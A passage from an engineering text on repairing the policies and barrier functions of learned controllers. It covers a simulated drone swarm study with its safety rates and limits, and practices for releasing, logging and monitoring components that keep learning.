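They tested the method on a simulated drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on unsafe states that the drone had already reached raised this to 96.61%, and retraining on the broken conditions as well raised it to 99.13%. The condition on the rate of change held 45% of the time before the repair and about 91% after it. The drone was still in an unsafe state nearly 1% of the time, so the repaired barrier function did not prove it safe. The researchers also repaired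 the barrier function for a simulated ship without changing its policy. They did not test the method on physical machines, and they acknowledge that a repair could in principle make a policy worse, although this never happened in their experiments.

The repair happens between runs, so the repaired policy is a retrained component and should go through the release procedure. Engineers can handle much other learning the same way, by letting a copy of the component learn in the background while a fixed version controls the machine. The copy takes over only after it passes the joint tests. Ashmore and colleagues recommend recording a model's inputs, and its internal state if that changes, so that investigators can later explain what the model did.

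A damaged aircraft may need to use what it learns at once, with no time to test it first. Engineers can then put a fixed limit on the size of the learned correction and monitor both the correction and the residual, which is the disagreement that remains after the correction is applied. For example, if a tracker continuously learns to expect whatever bias it finds between the detector and the radar, the residual will return to zero even if the camera or the radar has slipped out of position. The growing correction may be the only sign in the trace that one of them has moved.
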